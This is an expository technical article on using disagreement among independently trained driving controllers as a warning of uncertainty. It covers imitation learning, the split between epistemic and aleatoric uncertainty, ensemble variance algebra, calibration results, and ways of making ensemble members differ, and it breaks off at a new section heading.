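# Disagreement among independent driving controllers as a signal of uncertainty

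## Driving controllers, uncertainty and the idea of comparing several systems

A driving controller is a system that turns a car's sensor data into driving commands or a planned path. Engineers can train several controllers separately, give them all the same scene and measure how much their outputs differ. A large difference suggests that the controllers did not learn to handle the scene, and the car can then alert a person, slow down or stop. Researchers call the set of controllers an ensemble and each controller a member.

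A car approaches roadworks where the faded lane markings run straight ahead, but a line of cones leads traffic left across them. One controller follows the markings and steers straight. Another follows the cones and steers four degrees left. An observer who sees only the two steering angles can infer that at least one controller is wrong if only one path is safe, but cannot tell which one, or whether both are. The difference does not prove that there is danger, because a car can pass some obstacles safely on either side. If both controllers had followed the markings, their steering angles would have matched, and the observer would have had no sign of the cones.

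Roadworks are a good example because they disrupt several driving habits at once. Sahu, Qian and colleagues (2026) point out in *WZPlanner* that lanes narrow or shift, shoulders become travel lanes, and detours appear that no map shows. Deployed systems have difficulty with roadworks too. On May 18, 2026, seven driverless Waymo cars in the San Francisco Bay Area drove between the cones of a lane closure and into freeway lanes with active construction. Waymo later recalled 3,871 driving systems. In its filing with NHTSA, the US road-safety regulator, the company attributed the problem to a failure to recognise the construction zone, too high a priority on avoiding other freeway hazards, or both (*Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035*, 2026). Comparison with a second controller would have exposed either fault only if the second controller did not have the same fault.

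### What a controller takes in and puts out

Inputs differ from car to car. *Planning-Oriented End-to-End Autonomous Driving* (Guan, Liu and colleagues, 2026), a survey of learned driving systems, lists camera images, radar, lidar (which measures distance with laser pulses), the car's own motion, maps and route instructions such as "turn left". The output may be a steering and throttle value, or a series of points the car should pass through over the next few seconds.

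Older designs divide the work among four modules. Perception detects objects and estimates their positions and speeds. Prediction forecasts where they will be a few seconds later, planning chooses a path, and control converts the path into steering, throttle and braking. *The Era of End-to-End Autonomy* (2026) credits this arrangement with easier debugging, since engineers can improve or replace one module at a time. Its weakness is that each module relies on the output of earlier ones, so if perception misses a traffic cone, every later module works from incorrect information.

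An end-to-end network replaces the chain with a single learned mapping. The controllers in Michelmore, Kwiatkowska and Gal's *Evaluating Uncertainty Quantification in End-to-End Autonomous Driving Control* (2018) take pixels from a front-facing camera and return a steering angle, with no intermediate step where an engineer could check whether the network detected the cones. Many recent systems keep distinct parts for perception, prediction and planning but train them together to improve the final driving plan, and Guan and colleagues count these as end-to-end too.

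Comparing controllers is attractive largely because different designs can fail in different ways at the same roadworks. Sahu and colleagues describe a modular system that switches between following the map, the lane and the edge of the work zone, so it depends on picking the right mode. Another system groups cones by geometry and can merge cones on opposite sides of the road into one barrier, which makes an open corridor look blocked. End-to-end networks also vary. Four of them had average driving scores between 26.1 and 64.4 on 211 simulated work-zone routes, and the two best were versions of a network that Sahu and colleagues had built for work zones. For an alarm based on disagreement, it matters more whether the networks failed on the same routes, which the averages do not show.

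Comparing systems also requires an output that all of them produce. In *Can Autonomous Vehicles Identify, Recover From, and Adapt to Distribution Shifts?*, Filos, Tigas and colleagues (2020) work with planned paths, and a conventional low-level controller turns the chosen path into steering, braking and throttle. Systems with very different internal designs can be compared by their planned paths.

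### Learning to drive from recordings

Many learned controllers are trained by imitation. Engineers record an expert driving, pair each scene x with the path y the expert took, and adjust the network's parameters θ until it gives the expert's paths high probability. In the notation of Filos and colleagues, training looks for the θ that maximises the average of log q(y | x; θ) over the recordings, where q is the probability the network assigns to path y in scene x. Michelmore and colleagues train one of their networks more simply, by minimising the squared difference between its steering angle and the recorded one.

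Either way, the network is trained only to match the driver in scenes that the recordings contain. This causes problems under distribution shift, when situations on the road differ from those in the training data. The shift may come from the surroundings, such as a first snowfall, a new city, or cones laid across old lane markings. The controller can also cause it through its own mistakes. Good drivers rarely let the car drift towards the edge of the lane, so recordings hold few examples of recovering from there. An imitator that drifts a little enters scenes that are rare in its training data, makes more mistakes, and drifts further.

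Ross, Gordon and Bagnell (2010), in *A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning*, quantify how an imitator's mistakes can compound. Suppose an imitator errs with probability ε at each step when it sees the scenes the expert saw. If mistakes did not lead to further mistakes, it would make Tε mistakes on average over T steps. Because one mistake can take the imitator into unfamiliar scenes, the number can reach the order of T²ε. For an error rate of one in a thousand and a drive of 100 steps, these formulas give 0.1 and 10 mistakes respectively. Their remedy, DAgger (dataset aggregation), lets the imitator drive, asks the expert for the right action in each scene the imitator reached, adds the answers to the training data and trains again. Under suitable conditions, the number of mistakes then grows only linearly with T.

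The theoretical results are worse for continuous actions such as steering. In *The Pitfalls of Imitation Learning when Actions are Continuous*, Simchowitz, Pfrommer and Jadbabaie (2025) proved that errors can grow exponentially with the number of steps if the imitator's output varies smoothly and without randomness, even in systems that naturally damp small disturbances. They also proved that plain imitation avoids this problem when the expert's recordings spread widely enough around the usual route. The exponential growth is a worst case, proved on specially constructed problems, and a real car may do far better. But the result explains how a controller can closely match recorded driving and still leave the road.

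### Two kinds of uncertainty

An alarm ought to go off when the controller lacks knowledge, but lack of knowledge is only one reason for being unsure. The usual vocabulary in computer vision owes much to Kendall and Gal (2017), in *What Uncertainties Do We Need in Bayesian Deep Learning for Computer Vision?*

Epistemic uncertainty comes from lack of knowledge, and more or better training data could reduce it. Michelmore and colleagues give the example of a network trained only on highways that then receives an image of a dirt track. Aleatoric uncertainty comes from chance or ambiguity in the scene itself, and more data of the same sort would not remove it. For example, a pedestrian at the kerb may step out or wait, and more recordings would improve the estimate of how often people step out without revealing what this person will do. In the street images that Kendall and Gal analysed, aleatoric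 uncertainty rose along the edges of objects and for objects far from the camera, while epistemic uncertainty rose in visually difficult regions, including a footpath that the network failed to identify.

The boundary between aleatoric and epistemic uncertainty depends on a system's sensors. *JUCAL* (2026) notes that measuring an additional feature can reduce aleatoric uncertainty. A shape in fog may stay ambiguous to any system that has only a camera but be clear to one that also has radar, so the same scene can be uncertain in different ways for two controllers with different sensors.

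Some researchers doubt the division between aleatoric and epistemic uncertainty. Bickford Smith and colleagues (2024), in *Rethinking Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty*, found that published work uses each term for several different mathematical quantities, and they argue that two categories are too few. *Position* (2025), a paper on language-model agents, reviews experiments in which aleatoric estimates identified unfamiliar inputs about as well as epistemic estimates did, and epistemic estimates predicted disagreement among human labellers about as well as aleatoric ones. This bears directly on driving because disagreement between ensemble members is the standard epistemic estimate. A spread in steering angles does not by itself show which kind of uncertainty caused it, though the distinction still helps engineers think about which problems more data would fix.

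### Why one network gives little warning

A basic steering network outputs only a steering angle. On the dirt track, the highway network outputs an angle in the same format as it does on a highway, with no indication that the angle is a guess.

Networks that choose among fixed options give each option a probability, which makes them look more informative. Most compute these probabilities with the softmax function, which raises the constant e to the power of each option's score and divides each result by their total, so that the probabilities add up to one. If "straight" scores 8 and "left" scores 2, "straight" gets 99.8 percent, a figure that depends only on the difference between the scores. Training shapes the scores for familiar scenes but does little to restrain them elsewhere, so an unfamiliar scene may well produce the same scores. Michelmore and colleagues therefore treat softmax probabilities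 as a poor guide to confidence.

Engineers can also train the network to predict its own margin of error, σ, along with its answer f(x). Kendall and Gal use a training penalty of (y − f(x))²/2σ² + ½ log σ² for each example. A large σ reduces the penalty for an error but increases the logarithmic term, so the network learns, from the training examples alone, to widen σ where they are noisy. This σ tracks aleatoric uncertainty, and Kendall and Gal stress that it cannot identify inputs unlike the training data.

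They open their paper with a crash in May 2016, in which the perception system of an assisted-driving car mistook the white side of a trailer for bright sky and a person died. They suggest that the system would likely have avoided the disaster if it had been able to assign high uncertainty to that error. The conjecture is reasonable, but it assumes that the uncertainty would have been high at that moment, which is the difficult thing to achieve.

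### Three things called an ensemble

Nobody can tell from a single answer how much of it comes from the training data and how much from chance during training. Comparing several answers may reveal the difference. Researchers obtain them in three ways, and use the word "ensemble" for all three.

One way to get several controllers is to train the same network design several times on the same recordings, starting from different random values. The copies should produce similar outputs where examples are plentiful, but the different starting values can lead to very different outputs where examples are missing. Grewal, Tonella and Stocco (2024), in *Predicting Safety Misbehaviours in Autonomous Driving Systems using Uncertainty Quantification*, built their ensemble this way from DAVE-2, a steering network from Nvidia. They measure uncertainty by the variance of the outputs, which is the average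 squared distance from their mean. Filos and colleagues also train copies of one design, but use the variance of the log probabilities that the copies assign to a proposed path.

A less demanding method draws random variations from one trained network. Dropout randomly switches off units of the network during training, and engineers can leave it on afterwards so that each pass over the same image gives a slightly different answer. Michelmore and colleagues passed every image through their network 128 times and still kept up with a simulator that sent about six frames a second. All 128 answers come from one set of learned weights, so they form an ensemble only in a loose sense.

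A multi-system ensemble consists of separate driving systems that differ in design, data or sensors, not just in their random starting values. *Arguing Machines* (Fridman, Ding and colleagues, 2017) describes one that pairs Tesla's Autopilot with the researchers' own network.

Results for one of these arrangements do not carry over to the others, and most published evidence on driving seems to concern restarted copies of a single network. These copies share a design and learn from the same recordings, including any gaps in them. If no recording shows cones laid across old paint, all the copies may follow the paint, and their agreement will look the same as agreement on the correct path. A shared blind spot is a kind of situation in which all members make nearly the same mistake. Separately built systems are more likely to avoid one, but how much more likely has to be measured. Two such systems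 may also differ on an ordinary road when both are driving well, merely because one drives nearer the kerb, and an alarm has to tolerate that.

### Where the idea came from

Engineers compared the outputs of redundant machines long before anyone trained a neural network to drive. Designers of aircraft and spacecraft installed several identical computers and had them vote, so that a broken unit could be identified when its output differed from the others. Voting doesn't detect programming errors, because identical programs contain the same ones. In the 1970s computer scientists therefore proposed that separate teams write several versions of a program from one specification, and later experiments tested whether such versions fail independently.

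Machine learning researchers used ensembles for a different purpose, to improve accuracy. They averaged or pooled the answers of several networks because the combination tended to beat its members. Fridman and colleagues cite an image-recognition ensemble of seven versions of one network, which differed only in how training sampled and ordered the images. Learned driving goes back to the late 1980s and ALVINN, a small network that mapped road images to steering commands. *Action Chunking and Exploratory Data Collection Yield Exponential Improvements in Behavior Cloning* (2025) traces the documentation of the problem of compounding mistakes to the 1988 work on imitation by ALVINN's creator, Dean Pomerleau. Nvidia's DAVE-2, later renamed PilotNet, revived the approach with a much larger network that learned from human drivers and steered a car on real roads.

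Fridman and colleagues used the disagreement between systems, which averaging discards, to decide when to call a person. Before turning to cars, they tested this on photographs with two image-recognition networks, ResNet-50 and VGG-16. The two gave different labels to 23.3 percent of the images. If a person had corrected all of these, the share of wrong labels would have fallen from ResNet-50's 25.2 percent to 10.7 percent. The disagreements covered 57.6 percent of ResNet-50's mistakes. On the other 42.4 percent, both networks chose the same wrong label, so comparing them did not reveal the error.

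## Working out what disagreement and agreement show

When the two photograph networks gave different labels, at least one was wrong, but they also gave the same wrong label many times. The same holds for steering angles. Krogh and Vedelsby (1994), in *Neural Network Ensembles, Cross Validation, and Active Learning*, used a short piece of algebra to derive the exact relationship between disagreement and error for ensembles of neural networks.

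Suppose the members return the angles v₁, v₂ and so on for one scene. Call their mean m and the right angle t. Each member's error has two parts, its distance from the mean and the mean's distance from the right answer:

vᵢ − t = (vᵢ − m) + (m − t)

Squaring both sides gives

(vᵢ − t)² = (vᵢ − m)² + 2(vᵢ − m)(m − t) + (m − t)²

Now average over the members. The middle term vanishes, because distances from a mean always add up to zero, and this remains:

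average of (vᵢ − t)² = (m − t)² + average of (vᵢ − m)²

The members' average squared error equals the squared error of their mean plus their variance. The variance does not involve t, so a car can calculate it on the road, where nobody supplies the right answer. Here are three sets of five steering angles for a scene in which the right angle is 0 degrees:

| Angles (degrees) | Average squared error | Squared error of the mean | Variance |
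|---|---|---|---|
| 2, 3, 4, 5, 6 | 18 | 16 | 2 |
| −4, −2, 0, 2, 4 | 8 | 0 | 8 |
| 4, 4, 4, 4, 4 | 16 | 16 | 0 |

Since a squared error is never negative, the variance is a lower bound on the average squared error. An observer who sees only the angles from −4 to 4 knows that the average squared error is at least 8, so some member is off by at least 2.8 degrees. This holds for any scene, however strange, and any training method, as long as there is one right angle.

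The variance sets no upper bound on the error. Adding ten degrees to every angle in the first row leaves the variance at 2 but raises the average squared error from 18 to 198. The five matching angles of 4 have a large error and no variance. As Krogh and Vedelsby put it, low disagreement "does not necessarily imply a low error". The variance can also rank scenes in the wrong order. An alarm that goes off when the variance exceeds 5 would miss the first row but go off for the second, where the members are closer to the right answer on average and their mean is exactly right.

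That second alarm is false if the car steers by the mean, which is on course, but it may be justified if the car steers by one controller, which could be four degrees off. At the roadworks, one controller steers straight and the other steers four degrees left. The variance is 4, so at least one of them is off by two degrees or more. If the cones mark the only safe path, steering by the mean is also unsafe, because two degrees left follows neither the cones nor the old paint.

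Krogh and Vedelsby wanted their networks to disagree because, for a given average member error, more variance among the members makes their mean more accurate. An alarm also needs the variance to be high in the scenes where errors are large, which the algebra doesn't guarantee and training has to produce. If all members fit the training examples closely, they must nearly agree there, so large variance can only occur some way from those examples. In a test with five small networks, each trained on 160 examples of a square wave, the variance followed the error closely, though not perfectly. Krogh and Vedelsby also trained an ensemble on selected examples, each time choosing the input with the most disagreement out of 800 random ones. It learned better than an ensemble that received random examples, which suggests that disagreement pointed to missing knowledge, at least for a function of a single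 variable.

Statisticians call the error that members share bias. If a controller is trained many times, with new recordings and new random starting values each time, its expected squared error is the sum of the noise in the scene, the variance between the trained controllers, and the square of the bias, which is the error of their average. Jiménez, Jürgens and Waegeman (2025), in *Position: Epistemic Uncertainty Estimation Methods Are Fundamentally Incomplete*, object that ensembles estimate epistemic uncertainty from the variance and leave out the bias, although bias is also lack of knowledge. They trained an ensemble on an artificial curve that wiggles sharply in one region, with almost no noise there. Regularisation, which pushes training towards simpler functions, made the members smooth over the wiggles in the same way, so their disagreement stayed low. Each network also estimated the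 noise in the data, and these estimates rose because they included the networks' shared error.

### When the answer is a choice

Some controllers choose from a list of actions, such as "keep lane", "change left" or "stop". If exactly one choice is right, then whenever two controllers disagree, at least one of them is wrong, so their disagreement rate cannot exceed the sum of their error rates.

The rate at which two controllers disagree gives a minimum for the sum of their error rates, and an engineer can measure it without knowing the right answers. Suppose controller A chooses wrongly in 50 of 1,000 scenes and controller B in 30, so their error rates add up to 8 percent. If they never fail in the same scene, they disagree in 80 scenes, the most possible, and the minimum is also 8 percent. If B's 30 errors all repeat A's, they disagree only in the 20 scenes where A fails alone, and the minimum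 is 2 percent. For the photograph networks, the disagreement rate of 23.3 percent implies only that at least one of them mislabelled 11.65 percent or more of the photographs, and 11.65 percent is less than half of ResNet-50's actual error rate.

The bound fails when two manoeuvres are acceptable. For example, if a van is stalled in the middle of a wide one-way street, one controller may always pass it on the left and the other always on the right. They then disagree every time, although neither makes an error.

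Steering angles have the same problem. The algebra still works for any value of t, but more than one angle can be right. Say the recorded driver passed the van at four degrees left, and the two controllers steer four degrees left and four degrees right. The mean of their angles is straight ahead, which would drive the car into the van. Measured against the recording, their squared errors are 0 and 64, which average 32, or 16 for the squared error of the mean plus 16 for the spread around it. This calculation counts steering right as a serious mistake, although it is also a safe way to pass the van.

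Filos and colleagues avoid part of this problem by comparing the scores the members give to the same path. One network can give high probability to paths on both sides of an obstacle, so members count as agreeing if they all rate both left and right as plausible. The method helps only if every member learned both options from the recordings.

### Members as models that fit the data equally well

Bayesian statistics gives a reason to expect controllers to disagree where knowledge is missing. It starts with a prior, which assigns a weight to every possible parameter setting of the network before any data arrive. It then multiplies each weight by the probability of the recorded driving under that setting and rescales the weights to add up to one, which gives the posterior. Settings that fit the recordings well keep substantial weight, but they can produce different driving at roadworks that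 no recording covers.

Nobody can calculate the full posterior for a large network, so Filos and colleagues approximate it with their separately trained networks. When each network also predicts its own noise, the usual formula for total variance is the average of the predicted noise variances plus the variance of the networks' mean predictions (Kirsch, 2024, *(Implicit) Ensembles of Ensembles*). If five networks steer at 2, 3, 4, 5 and 6 degrees and each predicts a noise variance of 9, the total is 9 + 2 = 11.

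This reading assumes, among other things, that some setting of the network is correct, which engineers can't take for granted. Wilson and Izmailov (2020), in *Bayesian Deep Learning and a Probabilistic Perspective of Generalization*, explain that Bayesian averaging treats one hypothesis as true and averages only because there isn't yet enough data to identify it. With more data, the posterior concentrates on one hypothesis and the disagreement disappears. If every available setting is wrong about some kind of scene, the members can converge on the same wrong answer.

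Another assumption is that training draws members fairly from the posterior. Kirsch points to several reasons to think it roughly does: random starting values, the randomness of the training procedure, and weight decay (a penalty on large parameters), which acts like a prior. But D'Angelo and Fortuin observe in *Repulsive Deep Ensembles are Bayesian* (2021) that nothing in ordinary training stops two members from settling on the same solution. *Deep Ensembles from a Bayesian Perspective* (2021) approximates the posterior with a few isolated points, one for each trained solution. According to *Am I Confused or Is This Confusing?* (2025), an ensemble would not converge to the true posterior even with infinitely many members.

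Loaiza-Ganem, Villecroze and Wang (2025), in *Deep Ensembles Secretly Perform Empirical Bayes*, reply that ensembles are exactly Bayesian if the prior may be learned from the data. They show that an unrestricted learned prior puts all its weight on the settings that fit the data best. Because these settings fit equally well, the data don't favor one over another, and the posterior is identical to the prior. An ensemble averages over a few of these settings. The proof assumes that a best fit exists and that training reaches it. The result offers little reassurance, though, because a prior confined to a few points gives no weight to the many settings that fit almost as well and might steer differently at the roadworks.

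Retraining a controller on the same recordings also reveals only part of the uncertainty that the data leave. The copies differ because training is random, so their spread does not show how a different month of recordings would have changed them all. Jiménez and colleagues count this as a second gap. *Deep Ensembles for Epistemic Uncertainty* (2025) describes the spread in the same way but finds that randomness in training appears to account for most of the epistemic uncertainty in its experiments, which would make the gap smaller.

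The Bayesian reading hardly applies to a multi-system ensemble. Bernardino and Aparicio (2026), in *Disagreeing for All the Wrong Reasons*, note that independently trained architectures are not samples from any posterior, so they do not claim that disagreement is a calibrated probability of error. They also simulated ensembles of 3 to 50 classifiers and compared scores for finding the ensemble's errors when people can review only a tenth of the cases. The share of errors found was 13 to 65 percentage points lower with disagreement alone than with total uncertainty, which also includes each member's own uncertainty. Disagreement misses cases where all the members are unsure in the same way. If every member gives "left" 51 percent and "right" 49 percent, they agree completely but may well be wrong. The simulation used artificial data with built-in uncertainty shared by all members, so the size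 of the loss may not carry over to cars. Controllers that output only an angle also give no measure of their own uncertainty to add to the disagreement.

Larger networks may disagree less for reasons unrelated to knowledge. Kirsch divided 24 image classifiers into groups, from 24 groups of one to two groups of twelve, and averaged the outputs within each group. With larger groups, the averages differed less from one another, even on photographs of house numbers, which the classifiers had never learned. Detection of these unfamiliar images also got somewhat worse. Kirsch suspects that wide networks average internally in a similar way. In tests on handwritten digits, wider networks disagreed less on both familiar and unfamiliar images, yet disagreement separated the two slightly better. A low absolute level of disagreement is therefore weak evidence of knowledge, though disagreement may still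 rank scenes by how unfamiliar they are.

The most direct counterexample comes from robotics. In *Nothing to Disagree About*, Khan and Šiljak (2026) trained three networks to predict what a simulated robot would see after pushing a block. Under familiar conditions, disagreement ranked the physical errors of one-step predictions fairly well, with a correlation of 0.56. When they made the floor slippery mid-run, physical error rose to 2.79 times its normal level, while disagreement fell to 0.77 times its normal level. A change of lighting, which did not affect the block's motion, raised disagreement more than any change in friction did. The networks had not learned to use the block's response to earlier pushes, which would have revealed the slippery floor, and different starting values cannot make networks disagree about something that none of them represents. This mechanism does not depend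 on robots or blocks, but whether driving controllers react this way to an icy road is an open question.

### When average disagreement equals average error

If two networks have the same error rate, their disagreement rate can be anywhere from zero to twice that rate. Jiang, Nagarajan and colleagues (2021), in *Assessing Generalization via Disagreement*, found that the two rates were much closer than these bounds require. They trained pairs of image classifiers that differed only in their random starting values, and measured both rates on new images. With 10,000 training images, the networks averaged an error rate of 33.7 percent and a disagreement rate of 30.7 percent. When the paired networks also learned from separate sets of images, the figures were 33.6 and 34.8 percent. An engineer could have estimated the error rate fairly well from the disagreement rate, without labels for the new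 images.

Their explanation is calibration. An ensemble is calibrated if, among all the cases where 80 percent of the trained networks choose "left", left is correct 80 percent of the time, and likewise for every other percentage. In those cases, two networks drawn at random disagree with probability 0.8 × 0.2 + 0.2 × 0.8 = 0.32. A single network drawn at random errs with the same probability, because the correct answers are split between left and right in the same proportions as the networks' votes. With any share q in place of 0.8, both probabilities equal 2q(1 − q), so averaging over all the values of q gives equal rates of disagreement and error for the whole collection.

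The equality is between averages over many cases and many training runs. Jiang and colleagues report that disagreement on individual images is often higher or lower than error, and that these differences cancel out. The averages are good enough to estimate how often a controller will fail in a new city, but an alarm has to work for the specific scene in front of the car. Five controllers can all make the same four-degree steering error in one scene without contradicting the theorem, as long as disagreement exceeds error in enough other scenes.

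The equality is even harder to rely on under distribution shift. Jiang and colleagues also tested classifiers on photographs, paintings, cartoons and sketches of the same seven kinds of object. For networks pretrained on a large general image collection, the equality roughly held for most combinations of training and test styles. It failed for those trained on photographs and tested on cartoons or sketches, and for those trained on sketches and tested on photographs.

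Kirsch and Gal (2022), in *A Note on "Assessing Generalization of SGD via Disagreement"*, argue that the method is circular. The theorem requires calibration on the new data, but checking calibration requires labels, and anyone who has labels can measure the error directly. The way around this would be to assume that calibration carries over from familiar data. To test that assumption, they trained 25 networks on one image collection and tried them on another with the same categories but partly different sources. Calibration was worse on the new collection, and in both collections it got worse as disagreement rose, which is when calibration would matter for an alarm. Jiang and colleagues added the caveat about labels to their paper after reading a draft of the criticism.

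Kirsch and Gal also show that the theorem holds for a single network with calibrated probabilities, if two answers drawn at random from those probabilities replace the answers of two networks. The disagreement rate in the theorem therefore measures total uncertainty, which includes ambiguity in the scene as well as epistemic uncertainty. Still, in their experiments the error rate rose almost linearly with disagreement, even on the new collection. Given this pattern, which the calibration theory doesn't explain, disagreement could be a useful warning even if it isn't an accurate estimate of error.

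Later researchers have tried to obtain guarantees under distribution shift by provoking disagreement. *On the Bayes Inconsistency of Disagreement Discrepancy Surrogates* (2025) describes how Rosenfeld and Garg (2023) bound a model's error on new, unlabelled data by searching for a second model that disagrees with it there as much as possible while still agreeing with it on familiar data. If a thorough search finds little disagreement, that is stronger evidence of low error than agreement between copies that happened to come out alike. Training cannot directly maximise the number of disagreements, so it maximises a smoother substitute. The 2025 paper proves that the existing substitutes can be optimised perfectly without reaching the greatest possible disagreement.

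## Choosing and training controllers that differ

Controllers tend to agree on an unfamiliar scene unless their training differed, so engineers have to introduce differences. The cheapest way is to start training each controller from different random values, and the most expensive is to have a second team develop a controller using its own cars and recordings. Anything the controllers still have in common can lead them to make the same mistakes.

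### One design and one set of recordings

A toy controller shows how random starting values lead to disagreement. It multiplies the position of the lane markings by one weight and the position of any cones by another, and steers by the sum. The recordings contain no cones, so the cone input is always zero during training. Training changes each weight in proportion to its input, which leaves the cone weight at its random starting value. Copies trained from different starting values agree on ordinary roads, but at the roadworks each one multiplies the cones' position by a different random number, so they steer differently.

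*Epistemic Uncertainty Is Not the Reducible Kind* (Young, 2026) gives a formula for the variance of such copies when they fit their training data exactly. The variance is α² times the squared size of the part of the input that the training data never covered, where α is the scale of the random starting values. An engineer chooses α, and doubling it quadruples the variance without changing how much the copies have learned about cones. The amount of disagreement is therefore a poor measure of how much they have left to learn.

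Real networks combine their inputs over many layers, and copies may generalize in nearly the same way. *Do Deep Ensembles Actually Capture Uncertainty in Graph Neural Networks?* (2026) found that ensemble members of this type, which process data arranged as connected points, had different weights but computed nearly the same function, even under distribution shift, where their errors grew. Giving each member the training examples in a different order adds little disagreement. In language models, *Scaling Laws of Ensemble Uncertainty in Language Models* (Ravanbakhsh, Nitchi and Ngo, 2026) measured only about 4 percent more disagreement when the order changed along with the starting values.

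Engineers can also resample the recordings so that each controller trains on a different set. Zhou, Cao and colleagues (2023) did this in *Identify, Estimate and Bound the Uncertainty of Reinforcement Learning for Autonomous Driving*, for a simulated car turning left across oncoming traffic. Their members have identical structures but different starting values, and each learns from its own sample, drawn with replacement from the full dataset until it is as large as the original. Any given recording is missing from about 37 percent of such samples, so if only one recording shows cones laid across old paint, roughly a third of the members never see it and may steer differently from the rest. If ten recordings show it, practically every member sees at least one. Resampling cannot add a situation that no recording shows, so the method exposes situations that are rare in the recordings better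 than those that are absent.

A drawback of resampling is that each member learns from fewer distinct examples. *No One Representation to Rule Them All* (Gontijo-Lopes, Dauphin and Cubuk, 2021) cites experiments by Nixon and colleagues (2020) in which ensembles of deep networks trained on resampled data were no more accurate than one network trained on all the data.

A third method adds a fixed random "prior" network to each member. Hoel, Wolff and Laine (2020), in *Tactical Decision-Making in Autonomous Driving by Reinforcement Learning with Uncertainty Estimation*, trained ten members to choose speeds and lane changes for a simulated truck. In reinforcement learning a controller tries actions and learns from rewards instead of copying a driver. Each member estimates the long-run reward of action a in situation s as

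Q(s, a) = f(s, a) + β p(s, a)

Each member's estimate is the sum f + βp, where f is a trained network, p is a prior network whose random parameters stay fixed, and β sets the weight of p. In familiar traffic, f has learned to cancel the arbitrary contribution of p, so the members' estimates agree. In unfamiliar traffic, f has not been trained to cancel it, so the differences between the members' prior networks show up in their estimates.

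The truck learned on a one-way highway, where the standard deviation of the members' estimates for the chosen action settled at about 1 percent of their mean. When Hoel and colleagues added an oncoming vehicle, this ratio exceeded 20 percent. They compared their ensemble with a single network, but not with an ensemble that lacked the prior networks, so the experiment does not show how much of the rise came from those networks. All ten members also received the same list of vehicle positions and speeds, so an object missing from the list, such as a fallen branch, cannot affect any member's estimates, however random the prior networks are.

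### Different designs, data and sensors

Gontijo-Lopes and colleagues measured which changes in training make image classifiers' errors differ most. They compared each of 82 classifiers with a standard one, ResNet-50, by counting the photographs that exactly one of the two classified correctly. They limited the main comparison to networks that were 74 to 78 percent accurate, so that differences in accuracy would not distort the result.

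| What differs from the standard network | Photographs on which only one of the two is right |
|---|---|
| Starting values only | 8.5% |
| Training settings, such as the learning rate | 8.5–11.3% |
| Architecture | 10.3–14.7% |
| Training objective | 12.5–12.8% |
| Training data, often with the objective | 12.5–23.0% |

Networks with different architectures combine parts of an image differently. ResNet-50 starts with small neighbouring patches, while a vision transformer, the architecture behind the 14.7 percent in the table, can relate distant patches from the first layer. Trained on the same recordings, one controller might rely on the unbroken edge of a painted line and the other on the spacing of objects along the road, but neither can learn about cones if the recordings contain none.

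Different training data can supply what is missing. The 23 percent figure is for ALIGN, a network that learned to match images with text from the web. Because ALIGN differs from ResNet-50 in both its objective and its data, the comparison cannot separate their effects. CLIP, another such network, did better than ResNet-50 on photographs of man-made things and worse on photographs of nature. Gontijo-Lopes and colleagues suspect that this is because CLIP's makers collected their data in a different way. Young proves that in some cases a single example from a new source removes uncertainty that no amount of data from the original source would reduce. For a controller trained only on open highways, a few recordings from roadworks could help more than another million kilometres of highway.

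Even ALIGN and ResNet-50 made errors that were far from independent. If their errors had been independent, exactly one of the two models would have been right on about 36 percent of the photographs, given their accuracies.

The number of photographs that exactly one of two networks classified correctly also doesn't show which network was right. A weaker version of CLIP, with an accuracy of 63 percent, differed from ResNet-50 in this way on 26.8 percent of the photographs, more than ALIGN did. The accuracies imply that the weaker CLIP was right and ResNet-50 wrong on about 7 percent of all photographs, and the reverse on about 20 percent. For ALIGN, the figures are 11 and 12 percent. If ResNet-50 were driving the car, ALIGN would expose more of its errors and raise fewer false alarms than the weaker CLIP, even though ALIGN differs from ResNet-50 in this way less often.

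Using different sensors makes the controllers differ earlier, in the data they receive. A camera records the brightness and colour of faded paint, while lidar measures the cones beside it as solid objects, whatever the paint's condition. Gontijo-Lopes and colleagues point out that combining sensors in signal processing relies on the sensors making independent errors. But if a camera controller and a lidar controller learn from the same driver on the same roads, both will lack examples of the same situations. Dense fog can also degrade both sensors.

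Separate development teams can differ in all of these respects, and in choices they don't notice making, such as which recordings to discard or how to label a half-open lane. This is the argument for pairing Autopilot with an outside network, as Fridman and colleagues did. But teams may also buy the same sensors, use the same public datasets and start from the same pretrained model. A car buyer or regulator would need to know about these overlaps before treating two brands of controller as independent.

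### Forcing members to differ

Starting values and resampling produce differences by chance. *A Unified Theory of Diversity in Ensemble Learning* (2023) contrasts such implicit methods with explicit ones, which train each new member to address the errors of earlier members. Engineers can also train all members together and reward them for disagreeing, by minimising

average error − λ × disagreement

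where λ sets the strength of the reward.

Abe, Buchanan and colleagues (2023), in *Pathologies of Predictive Diversity in Deep Ensembles*, tried four versions of this idea on 574 ensembles of image classifiers, mostly with four members each. Rewarding disagreement made 73 percent of 86 small-network ensembles more accurate. Of 134 large-network ensembles, it made 61 percent less accurate and had no statistically significant effect on another 29 percent. On ImageNet, a large photograph collection, the strongest reward lowered accuracy from 71.5 to 70.2 percent. Penalising disagreement, which ought to be harmful, left 74 percent of large-network ensembles as good as before or better.

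Abe and colleagues' explanation is that large networks already classify most images correctly and confidently. A reward for disagreement cannot target only the remaining errors, because nobody knows in advance which new images the ensemble will get wrong. They found that an ordinary ensemble would have correctly classified most of the images that gained the most disagreement. They were studying the accuracy of the ensemble's pooled answer, but the finding seems worse for an alarm based on disagreement, because extra disagreement on correct answers causes false alarms.

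Steering may be an exception. If a classifier is already sure of the right answer, any change moves it towards a wrong one, but errors in a steering angle can go left or right and cancel in the average. Abe and colleagues found that large networks with numerical outputs could benefit from the reward. However, they also cite Jeffares and colleagues (2023), who found that one of these methods led to degenerate solutions even for numerical outputs.

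Krogh and Vedelsby's algebra shows that with squared error and λ = 1, average error minus variance equals the squared error of the mean. Two members that steer ten degrees too far left and ten degrees too far right on a straight, empty road therefore score perfectly, even though their variance of 100 would signal uncertainty where there should be none. A smaller λ avoids this extreme but still rewards members for being wrong in opposite directions. In language models, Ravanbakhsh and colleagues found that a similar reward raised disagreement at every model size, mainly by making the individual members worse.

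Mixing architectures avoids this direct loss of accuracy, since each member can still be trained to be as accurate as possible. Abe and colleagues formed more than a thousand ensembles from a pool of 304 networks. Among ensembles whose members were equally good on average, those with mixed architectures did slightly better than those with a single architecture. But replacing the members with stronger networks helped far more, even though the stronger networks gave more similar answers. A company that selects every member for its driving score may therefore end up with controllers that drive well but rarely disagree. That is acceptable if they rarely disagree because they make fewer errors, but dangerous if the remaining errors are ones that all the members make.

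### Why larger networks disagree less

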